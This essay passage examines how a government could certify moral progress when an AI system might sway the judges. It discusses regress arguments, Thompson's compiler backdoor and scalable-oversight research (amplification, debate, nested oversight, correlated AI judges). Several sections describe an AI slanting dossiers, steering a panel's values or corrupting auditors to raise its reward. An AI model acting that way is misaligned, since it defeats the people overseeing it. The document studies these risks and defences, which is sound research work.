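In a separate exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead you. An equally capable AI on your side can predict that effect and warn you or explain the error. If this is right, Ruth can rely on an AI assistant of similar ability instead of out-arguing the system herself, but someone has to make sure the assistant is on her side.

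Dai replied with a harder case, in which the attacker's AI seems to be having an ordinary conversation with a person about right and wrong while steering her towards a chosen conclusion. The conclusion may be false, but neither she nor her assistant can find the error, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

Christiano accepted part of this. The defender sees only the message that arrives, not the ones the attacker discarded, so it may not be able to tell whether a message is unusually persuasive because the attacker selected it or because its conclusion is well supported. But he expected a pattern to emerge after a few messages, because the errors would keep pushing in the same direction.

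A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose each natural remark in a conversation pushes Ruth towards concern for insects by an amount that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who drafts ten remarks each time and sends the most persuasive gets an average push of about 1.5, which is unremarkable for any single remark. After 20 remarks the total is about 31, whereas 20 natural remarks would rarely add up to more than 9 in either direction. The defender would detect this, but only by assuming that honest conversation pushes Ruth nowhere on average. If the case for insects is good, honest remarks will also push her steadily towards it, so the defender can't determine whether she has moved too far without first judging how good the case is.

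Dai also considered the effects of relying on such defenders. He imagined an assistant that models what an uncompromised person would say and treats anything unusual as possible evidence of an attack. If someone honestly changed her mind in an unexpected direction, her own assistant might warn her that telling a friend would get her blocked, and moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. Christiano preferred to examine a message's likely effects rather than guess whether its sender was compromised. He also thought that people could put off most of their moral deliberation until rapid technological change was over. A government that wants a certificate every December can't wait that long. If its filter is wrong about which views are suspicious, the filter may also treat anyone who tries to correct it as an attacker.

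## Does a regress of certifiers have to defeat certification?

Someone could check a faulty filter, someone else could check the checker, and so on. The six-step argument set out earlier implies that this series never ends, but it doesn't settle whether a certificate is worth anything if the series is incomplete.

### Harmless and vicious regresses

A series can go on for ever without causing trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as an example. Every number has a successor, so there are infinitely many, and few people find this worrying. But suppose Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar and nobody has one fewer, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere.

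Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives us a reason to reject the theory that leads to it. The sugar regress looks vicious because each person has sugar only if the next person already had some. The philosopher Bob Hale calls such explanations transmissive, because the thing to be explained passes along the chain.

A certifier can be reliable without being certified. A thermometer can be accurate even if no one has tested it, and an honest, well-informed panel gives good verdicts even if no auditor ever visits. In the six-step argument, by contrast, a certifier can get reliability only from the next certifier. Under Step 1, a certificate is worth no more than the certifier's reliability. Step 5 adds a different requirement, that someone certify that reliability. Without an audit, the panel may be just as good, but the public has less reason to believe it.

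The public's confidence also comes in degrees. Suppose people think a panel is 70% likely to be sound. An auditor passes every sound panel, but she also passes 30% of corrupted ones. If she passes this panel, the chance that it is sound rises to 89%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the auditor is corrupt herself and passes everything. She would then pass 44% of corrupted panels overall, and her approval would raise the chance to 84%. That is five percentage points lower than it would be without the doubt about her, but still 14 points higher than before the audit.

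A further auditor could recover some of those five points, at some cost. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that some regresses are objectionable only when we weigh their overall costs and benefits. That seems a sensible way to assess whether to add a tenth auditor.

A sceptic will ask where the 70% and the 20% came from. Someone had to judge how trustworthy the panel and the auditor were, and the sceptic can ask why anyone should trust that person.

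### Stop, go in a circle, or go on for ever

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote in about 200 AD, described the general form of this difficulty. Anyone who defends a claim with reasons, and then defends those reasons, must stop at an assumption, go in a circle or go on for ever. Sextus thought that none of these was acceptable and that we should suspend judgement, but later philosophers have defended each of them.

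Foundationalists hold that a regress of justification can end in beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs and can support the rest. For certifiers, the equivalent is an anchor, something people accept as the end point for checking because it is trusted, fixed or testable without a further judge. Until 2019 the anchor for mass was a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Inspectors checked shop scales against standard weights, laboratories checked those weights against better ones, and the series ended at the cylinder, which had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition. Trade continued even though the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by roughly 50 micrograms over about a century.

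A government can't define moral improvement like this, because people could reasonably object that it had defined the wrong thing. But it can rely on narrower facts, such as whether a country's law allows one person to own another. Anyone can check that by reading the law, though convict leasing in the American South shows how much it leaves out.

Coherentists let beliefs support one another. In the crudest version, the panel vouches for the auditor and the auditor vouches for the panel, but they could do this even if both were dishonest. In Laurence BonJour's more plausible version, justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by being part of a coherent system. A panel's score might fit with death registers, inspectors' reports and letters from prisoners in a way that would be hard to arrange if the year had been bad. Institutions that have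 officials watch one another rely on something similar. But a coherent system can still be false, and if the AI system drafts the inspectors' reports and helps to compile the registers, it can make them agree.

Infinitists accept the endless series. Peter Klein, their best-known defender, argues that a justified belief needs an infinite supply of available reasons, each supporting the one before. Nobody could go through them all, but Klein denies that a reason has to get its force from the next one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks one claim might be a reason for another simply because it makes the other probable enough.

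Applied to certifiers, this suggests a provisional certificate, which would stand until someone raised a specific doubt. The government could order another check on any certifier whom people doubted. It would need to be able to carry out the next check, but would never have to complete the series. In practice it would run out of money and auditors, so the series could be long but not infinite. The checks also have to work, and another check adds nothing if the AI system has already influenced everyone who might carry it out.

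### Cases or methods first

The twentieth-century American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived an old puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To pick out good judgements, we seem to need a method for telling good from bad. But to check whether the method works, we seem to need some judgements we already know are good.

Methodists, as Chisholm called them, start with a method and accept whatever passes it. Particularists start with cases they are sure of and look for a method that gets those cases right. Sceptics say that neither can come first. Chisholm was a particularist. He admitted that this begged the question against the others, but he thought every answer to the problem did.

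Particularism suggests a practical test for a citizens' panel. Along with the real dossier, officials could give the members several on past cases, with names and dates changed. One might describe France's restoration of slavery in 1802. If the panel called that an improvement, anyone could see that something had gone wrong without a theory of morality or a further panel. The test would be harder to game if the AI system couldn't tell which dossier affected its reward.

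The test works only where people already agree on the answer. A panel could be right about slavery and corrupted about fly farming, and an AI system has more to gain from corrupting it on open questions. The choice of test cases also matters. If Alexander Stephens had set the test in 1861, he would have failed any panel that condemned slavery.

### Each judge, and all of them at once

Another gap in the regress argument is its move from one judge to all of them. Even if the AI system could influence any one judge, it doesn't follow that it could influence all of them together without anyone noticing.

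How much this helps depends on why judges fail. Suppose that each of k judges fails independently with probability p, and that a common cause, such as a slanted dossier they all read, defeats every judge at once with probability c. The chance that they all fail is

P = c + (1 − c)p^k

The table gives the result when each judge has a 20% chance of failing independently.

| Judges | No common cause | 1% chance of a common cause | 5% chance of a common cause |
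|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 5.03% |

If the judges have no common cause of failure, going from one judge to five makes complete failure hundreds of times less likely. If there is a 5% chance of a common cause, the first two extra judges help a great deal, the next two barely help, and no number of judges can bring the chance of complete failure below 5%. With three judges, cutting the chance of a common cause from 5% to 1% does far more good than adding two more judges, so the government would do better to spend its money on a separately compiled dossier than on a larger audit office.

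The formula also assumes that one sound judge is enough to stop a bad certificate. If a majority decides instead, a panel of three fails about 15% of the time, not 5.8%. But if every judge has a veto, and each wrongly objects to a good year 10% of the time, independently of the others, five judges will block 41% of good years. Officials who got tired of this would probably start overruling lone objectors, and so lose much of the protection.

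A more serious problem is that neither p nor c is fixed. An AI system rewarded for unanimous approval gains little by corrupting judges one at a time and a lot by finding something that sways them all, so training would tend to push it towards common causes. Nobody knows what c would be for a real panel and its auditors. If they all use the same AI system to look things up, 5% may be optimistic.

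### What a judge can't see

Judges may also fail together because they all miss the same thing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it.

Mahran represents an evaluator by a partition, which divides everything the evaluator might be shown into groups whose members it can't tell apart. It must therefore give everything in a group the same verdict. In his worked example, a judge marks solutions to problems. The reasoning can be valid or flawed and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the answer divides them into ten groups. Each contains one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning, and the judge must give both the same mark.

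A sharper evaluator could establish whether this judge's distinctions are fine enough for the job, but then someone has to ask the same about the sharper evaluator. Mahran points out that this series needn't be infinite. If there are only 20 possible solutions, a chain of ever sharper evaluators soon reaches one that can tell them all apart. In his words, "what fails is not length but grounding". Every step relies on an evaluator whose adequacy nobody has established, and any claim that the last evaluator misses nothing has to come from an evaluator who may be missing something. The AI system under assessment can't settle the matter either, because even if a sharper supervisor showed it that it was missing differences the supervisor could see, it couldn't tell whether the supervisor's answers about them were right.

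The regress is a strong argument against anyone who wants proof that a certifier is adequate. It is weaker against someone who wants to know whether 84% confidence is reasonable, since people can have evidence that a judge is good enough even if no one has certified that judge.

The same theory suggests how to build a better evaluator without finding a more discerning individual. Suppose a second judge reads only the reasoning. She sorts solutions into just two groups, valid and flawed, so she is much less discerning than the first judge, but together they can distinguish all 20 solutions. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator increases what a group can distinguish only if the new evaluator can tell apart at least one pair that no one else in the group can. So five copies of the judge who reads answers are no more discerning than one. Mahran also cites evidence that AI models' mistakes are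 becoming more alike, which is a reason not to use only AI models for the audit.

A related result limits what an AI system can hide when it controls only some of the evidence. Suppose the system writes the summary of a prison reform but can't influence inspectors' visits or prisoners' letters. If the panel checks these sources against each other, the system can use its summary to hide only what both the visits and the letters miss. This guarantee no longer holds if the system can also influence the inspectors.

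Mahran's model is about perception, so it covers only part of what a moral judge does. Two panel members may both see that a reform reduced reoffending and increased solitary confinement, yet disagree about whether it was an improvement. A judge who has been flattered or frightened may see every relevant difference and still give the wrong verdict. The model also makes some strong simplifying assumptions, such as that evaluators always respond the same way to the same input.

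### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Computer scientists have faced a similar regress and largely contained it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, asked how far one should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse, meaning hidden code that works against the user. He suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the program.

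His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the executable code a computer runs. A compiler's own source code also needs translating, usually by an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson's attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
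2. He makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it adds both changes to the result.
3. He translates this source code once, installs the new compiler and deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who reads the source code now finds nothing wrong, and translating it again puts the hidden code back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code would protect people from code they hadn't written entirely themselves. An attacker could hide the same trick in lower-level software or in the hardware's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to find. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

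Asking a trusted organisation to produce everyone's compilers wouldn't solve the problem. As Wheeler puts it, a central builder "simply moves the best point of attack", which is relocation in another field. He developed a different solution from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. In its simplest form, it uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler, A, against A's published source code:

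1. Use T to translate A's source code. The result, X, will look different from A inside, because T translates in its own way. But if the source code describes A truthfully, X should behave just as A does.
2. Use X to translate A's source code again.
3. Compare the new result with A, bit by bit.

If the source code is genuine and the two files match exactly, A contains nothing that isn't in its source. If A has hidden code, the files will differ, because A played no part in producing the new one. Wheeler (2009) proves this formally in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

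T doesn't have to be a better compiler than A. It can be slow and even contain malicious code, provided that code doesn't affect this translation. By "trusted", Wheeler means only that people have good grounds for confidence on that point. Ideally T shares no ancestry with A, or is older, since few attackers could plant a trick aimed at a compiler that didn't yet exist. People must also be able to trust the program that compares the files and the machines that run the test.

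Wheeler's method therefore doesn't remove the need for trust. In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, he accepted that one must eventually treat some components as trustworthy enough. Gadi Evron, a security specialist, replied that this made it "an endless process of trust", since one now trusts the second system. That is true, but the user needs to trust much less after the test, because she no longer has to assume that nobody tampered with A, only that nobody tampered with both A and the test in matching ways.

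### Comparing two value judgements

A government could copy the use of a second, independently built judge, but it would have trouble copying the exact comparison, because two honest panels can read the same dossier and return scores of 3 and 5. The gap might mean the AI system influenced one panel, or just that people differ. Wheeler warns that even with software, it is extremely difficult to show that a difference between files is harmless when an adversary may have caused it.

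Suppose each panel has 100 members, drawn at random, whose individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The two averages would differ by more than 1.1 points about 5% of the time by chance. If officials investigated only gaps larger than that, and the system had raised one panel's average by half a point, they would investigate in about one year in seven. If the system had raised both averages by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal the change.

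Two teams can still check much of the work around the panel by comparing their results exactly. In a public lottery for panel members, they can write separate programs that use the same published random number, and the programs should produce the same hundred names. They can also confirm that every member received an identical dossier and that the published rule turns the members' votes into the published score. Insulating a judge moves the weak point to other jobs, and these checks cover some of them. They don't cover deciding what goes into the dossier or judging the year.

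The government might try to extend them by writing a detailed moral standard, which would serve as the source code, and having two independent groups apply it. A more precise standard would lead honest groups to agree more often, but it would also make it easier for a society to satisfy the wording while missing the purpose. Agreement would show only that the groups had applied the standard as written. Wheeler's test has the same limit, since it shows that a compiler matches its source code but not that the source code is harmless. Citizens would still have to decide whether the standard was good, just as programmers still have to read the code.

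## Does the supervision of stronger AI by weaker judges meet the same regress?

People judging a whole year by a detailed moral standard would need help with the evidence. Much of that help would probably come from AI, so they would be relying on work they couldn't fully check. AI researchers call this scalable oversight, the problem of how weaker judges, human or AI, can supervise more capable AI systems. Three well-known designs for such supervision date from 2018, and each builds on a judge someone already trusts.

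### Amplification

Some tasks, such as setting economic policy, are too big for one person to judge. One could wait several years to see how the economy does, but that is a very slow way to train an AI system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose giving the person copies of the AI as assistants:

1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones.
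2. Copies of the AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the AI to give the combined answer directly.
5. The improved AI supplies the assistants for the next round, so the person can take on harder questions.

The AI answers at random at first, so the person does all the useful work. If everything goes well, the AI eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of her. A panel member using this method to assess a prison reform might ask one assistant about reoffending and another about solitary confinement, then weigh their answers herself.

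The final judge is the person who combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues say that the method has no external objective. The way she combines answers implicitly defines what counts as a good one, and this usually involves value judgements as well as facts. She would be far too slow to do this for every training question, so the researchers train another model to predict how she would split questions and combine answers, and use it to generate the AI's training data. Amplification therefore includes a model of its judge, with the weakness of any such model, although the researchers keep updating it with her real decisions.

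In their experiments, an AI learned five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked examples of splitting questions and combining the answers, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions this way, let alone moral ones.

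### Recursive reward modelling

The engineers' model of the citizens' panel is a reward model, meaning that its predictions serve as the AI system's reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests training AI with reward models in stages. A person first trains an AI on a task simple enough for her to evaluate alone. That AI then helps her evaluate the work of a more capable one, which she trains with the resulting ratings. She repeats the process, using the AI trained at each stage to help her evaluate the next.

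One example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the person judging it far too long, so she uses assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling and assess the prose. Each assistant's job is easier than writing a novel, and she can train each one separately.

Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate their staff and other managers evaluate them, all the way up to the chief executive. The person can step in at any level, so she remains the final judge, but she does a smaller share of the evaluation at each new level. She also has to make sure that the assistants together cover everything important. If none of them reports on solitary confinement, a system rewarded for reducing violence in prisons might isolate every prisoner.

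The design assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it. If it is, and errors stay small from one level to the next, an argument similar to mathematical induction supports trusting the whole series, because the first level is sound and every sound level produces another. The regress of certifiers has no such first level. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether small errors at one level cause larger ones at the next.

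### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't find an error herself can recognise it when the other debater points it out.

Part of the case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, such as whether a proposed route visits every town exactly once. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much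 larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to show it.

Tests of debate on written questions have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated questions about a short story for one or two turns, without significantly improving the judges' accuracy. The paper's own debates, on questions from the same collection, did improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three differences that may explain the improvement: in the 2023 debates, the judge decided when to stop, could question the debaters, and couldn't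 read any of the story. It also cites a study of AI debaters in which both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

A dishonest debater can still win by giving an argument with so many parts that nobody can find the faulty one. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. An honest opponent can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The opponent therefore knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one to challenge.

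The original theory avoided such difficulties by assuming that an honest debater had practically unlimited computing time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest one with far more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses hidden errors. One debater, the prover, still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% probability, which implies that about one is false. The prover can gain only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the factor is either. The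 guarantee has conditions, including that the final answer mustn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates.

More recent work also covers AI systems already in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines conformal techniques with methods for making an AI agent cautious. Conformal techniques generally use a sample of past cases to limit how often a system makes a certain kind of error. The paper offers formal guarantees for agents that take a long series of actions.

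### How large a gap can a judge bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games. A "Guard" tried to catch or stop an opponent called "Houdini". In one game, Debate, the Guard had to judge which of two debaters was right.

They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the chance that the Guard wins is

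p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, while a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a rating for general ability, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues examined how much a gain in general ability improved a model's rating in each game. On one set of questions, more capable models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading judges. In a game about finding hidden faults in code, greater ability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it.

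They used these results to model nested oversight, in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

As in the chain of idealised judges, small risks at each step add up. More steps can still be worthwhile because each supervisor faces a smaller gap in ability. In some of the modelled games, several steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. But when the opponent had the advantage even at equal general ability, a single step seemed to work best.

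The table gives predicted success rates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI under control | 9.4% |

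Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a Guard who acted at random would almost never win, so a 10% success rate there may reflect more skill than the Debate result.

These rates are predictions from fitted curves, as the researchers tested only single steps. They treated the steps as independent, and they told the models to deceive instead of training them to. Today's models are also much more capable than the ones tested, which may have changed how much each side gains from ability. The figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that stacking supervisors does not guarantee success.

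Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people repeat the whole process regularly and any failure is permanent. If the citizens' panel had a 5% chance of being corrupted each December and could never recover, the chance that it was still sound would fall below half after about 13.5 years. This result assumes that nobody can reverse a failure.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several AI judges give better protection than one if they make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them.

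Their measure of resemblance, called CAPA, starts from the fact that good models agree often just because both are usually right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, a simple version of the measure would give κ = 0.5. CAPA also takes account of how confident the models are, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

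Nine AI judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because models that resembled the judges also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

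Choosing a judge from a different developer may not help for long. Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. A panel of the best available AI judges might therefore be more likely to fail together (a higher c in the earlier common-cause formula) than a panel of mediocre ones. The finding is a correlation in multiple-choice tests, and nobody has shown that making models less alike would make them fairer judges.

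A weak supervisor can also teach a stronger model better when the two make different mistakes. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% their supervisors averaged after specialised training. The larger models improved most on tasks where the pair had initially made different mistakes. So a judge can improve an AI system without being better at everything, provided the judge has some knowledge the system lacks.

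Yu's (2025) review *When AIs Judge AIs* describes a similar result for AI judges that discuss an answer before scoring it. The judges agreed more with human raters when each had a different role, such as checking facts or considering the reader, but the benefit was smaller when they all had the same role. Because human ratings were the standard, the experiment couldn't reveal mistakes that the AI judges shared with the human raters.

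### Limiting the AI judge's authority

Another approach is to accept that an AI judge will sometimes be wrong and prevent it from having the last word. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system used for reviewing contracts and computer code. One AI proposes changes to another's instructions, and an AI judge called the Teacher assesses each proposal. The system applies a change only if

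M = 1 and T = 1

where M = 1 means that the change passed a set of fixed checks, and T = 1 means that the Teacher approved it. The system then runs its test cases again and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen. The Teacher can reject a change that passed the fixed checks but can't approve one that failed them.

In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks and repeat tests rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these made performance worse even though the Teacher had approved them, and one cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher read proposals without seeing how they worked in practice, so it could easily approve a change that looked sensible but did harm.

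Wahi also keeps some test cases away from the AI systems proposing and judging the changes, and plants others with reference answers that no honest analysis would produce. A perfect score then suggests that the system has seen the answers. In one early set of 47 contract cases, a badly written question accidentally worked as a planted case. The agents scored 100% with access to the answers and 68.1% after losing it.

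This is one engineer's report on a single family of models. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders can't reproduce the results. Wahi also acknowledges that the Teacher has the same faults as other AI judges, and that fixed checks catch only what someone thought to check for. The design reduces how much the system depends on the Teacher, which seems a realistic aim.

A government could run a similar test on the citizens' panel. It might slip in a dossier for an invented year and store an arbitrary "expected" score where the AI system might find it. If the panel returned exactly that score, officials would have good reason to suspect a leak. The test wouldn't detect a panel whose members had sincerely come to hold the views the system steered them toward. The government also couldn't repeat Wahi's most useful check, which requires test cases with known answers, because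 no one has a known answer to whether this year was better than last.

### Are the two problems the same?

Scalable oversight and the certification of moral progress both depend on a trusted base. Amplification relies on the person who combines the answers, and nested oversight relies on the first Guard. In Wahi's system, the base is a set of reference answers, which were sometimes wrong. A software fault labelled some contracts as compliant even though human reviewers had found violations. When the contract-reviewing AI correctly objected to missing tax clauses, the system treated this as a mistake and removed the rule from the AI's instructions, which raised the AI's score even though it now reviewed contracts less well.

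The base can also change without anyone intending it. Engineers scored 15 of Wahi's 54 collections of computer code, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. Most of the "human" standard therefore came from a model of human judgement. Wahi acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was no test at all.

One can go further and argue that there is only one problem here. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that when one language model approves another's claim, the approval is just a second claim of the same kind. The system has observed nothing new, so treating the approval as evidence is circular, even if the judge is more capable. They want systems to keep observations, such as sensor readings and database records, separate from statements generated by a model. The same reasoning applies to an auditor who approves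 a panel's verdict without examining any new evidence.

On this view, oversight experiments use questions with known answers only because researchers need those answers to score their methods. They intend the methods for questions that nobody can check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that training an AI on its own output works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse elsewhere. Moral progress might then be just a particularly hard case of a general difficulty. Oversight also already involves moral questions, since the person in amplification makes value judgements when she combines answers.

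Much of this is right, though Romanchuk and Bondar derive their circularity from particular assumptions about how AI systems are built. They also assume that the quality of an argument is never enough for knowledge. A coherentist would disagree, and even Romanchuk and Bondar allow that a validated rule of inference can support a conclusion without any new observation. A debater who exposes a mistake in a calculation has given the judge a good reason to change her mind, even if both debaters are language models.

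In the short-story experiments, researchers knew the answers, so they could hide the text from the judge, hold the debate and then check whether she was right. If debate works on a thousand such questions, that is some reason to expect it to work on a harder factual question. A moral judge's success on settled cases such as slavery is weaker evidence about disputed ones. Debate is supposed to reduce a big question to a claim small enough for the judge to check, but a debate about fly farming might end with the claim that pain matters equally in a fly and a dog. Nobody knows how to check that claim, even though it is easy to understand.

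Oversight can also take the standard as given. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed, external standard from improvement that also changes the standard, and say nearly all the work they surveyed is of the first kind. They add that their classification doesn't consider whether the standard is still the right one. Moral progress often involves changing the standard, as when people who had accepted the slave trade came to find it horrifying.

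Oversight researchers worry about an AI system that influences its judge. Leike and colleagues list interference with human feedback among the dangers of their design. But oversight researchers generally want the AI to do what the person intends, and treat interference as an obstacle to learning what that is. In certification, the person's intentions may themselves have gone wrong. Suppose that over several years the AI system has made the panel care less about prisoners. Amplification could then work perfectly and report what these members would conclude if they had a huge team of assistants who shared their outlook. A debater might point out that the system had changed the members' views, and some might reconsider, but the changed panel would still decide whether the change was for the better.

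The panel's error can be split into two parts:

error in the score = error in supervision + shift in the panel's standard

Suppose the supervision error is 2 points and the AI system's influence has made the panel 1 point too generous. Better oversight might cut the supervision error to 0.2, reducing the total from 3 points to 1.2. Most of the remaining error would then come from the shift in the panel's standard, which this kind of oversight isn't designed to find. Measuring that shift would bring back the problem of choosing a baseline.

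The government should probably still use these methods for the parts of the job that resemble ordinary oversight. Debate could help the panel discover that violence in prisons fell only because inmates were locked in their cells all day. Assistants could check thousands of reports from inspectors, and fixed rules could stop an AI judge from approving a dossier with missing records. The panel's members would then be much better informed when deciding whether life in the country had improved.

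## How have institutions guarded their guardians?

However well informed the panel's members are, someone still has to protect them from influence, and someone may have to watch the protectors. Courts, armies and treasuries had this problem long before AI existed. The most famous line about it comes from a joke about marriage in Juvenal's sixth satire, from the early second century AD. Old friends advise a husband to bolt the door and keep his wife indoors. Juvenal asks who will guard the guards themselves, and adds that a cunning wife will start with them. People rarely quote the second part, but it describes relocation well, because posting guards shows the wife whom she needs to win over.

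Plato took a more hopeful view about five centuries earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the guardians ruling the ideal city must not get drunk, because a guardian should always know where he is. His companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts Glaucon's optimism with Juvenal's cynicism and looks for a position between them.

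Plato's Socrates wants to test future guardians from childhood, to see whether argument, forgetfulness, pain, pleasure or fear can make them give up their belief that they should do what is best for the city. Those who pass are allowed almost no property and must live in houses that anyone can enter. A similar test might suit people about to serve on a citizens' panel, but someone would have to design it and decide who had passed.

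### The moves that the rules leave out

Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota, shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Some say that such an equilibrium enforces itself. Hurwicz disagrees in his Nobel lecture because this argument considers only the choices that the rules allow, and people can also cheat. He calls the game with both legal and illegal choices the "true game". Enforcement succeeds if cheating is less attractive than obeying in that game.

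For the citizens' panel, the AI system's legal choices are the policies it can recommend. Suppose the best policy would raise its score by 2 points and slanting the dossier would raise it by 4, but the engineers deduct 10 points whenever they catch it slanting. If q is the chance of catching it, slanting adds 4 − 10q points on average, which is less than 2 only when q is above 20%. But q depends on the people who check the dossier, and the system may be able to lower q by influencing them.

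Hurwicz accepts that an endless chain of guards would be useless, since nobody has an infinite supply of guards. But he observes that societies enforce many rules fairly well, and he describes several ways to end the chain. He wasn't writing about AI, so we should ask what would happen to each of these methods if one AI system influenced everybody involved.

### Spikes and honest judges

Some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit, and a tribal punishment that stranded the offender on an island without a boat, too far out to swim ashore. AI persuasion has no effect on such barriers. But a physical device can enforce only a physical rule, and the person with the key can switch it off. A time lock could keep the panel's ballot box shut until December, but it couldn't ensure that the votes inside were right.

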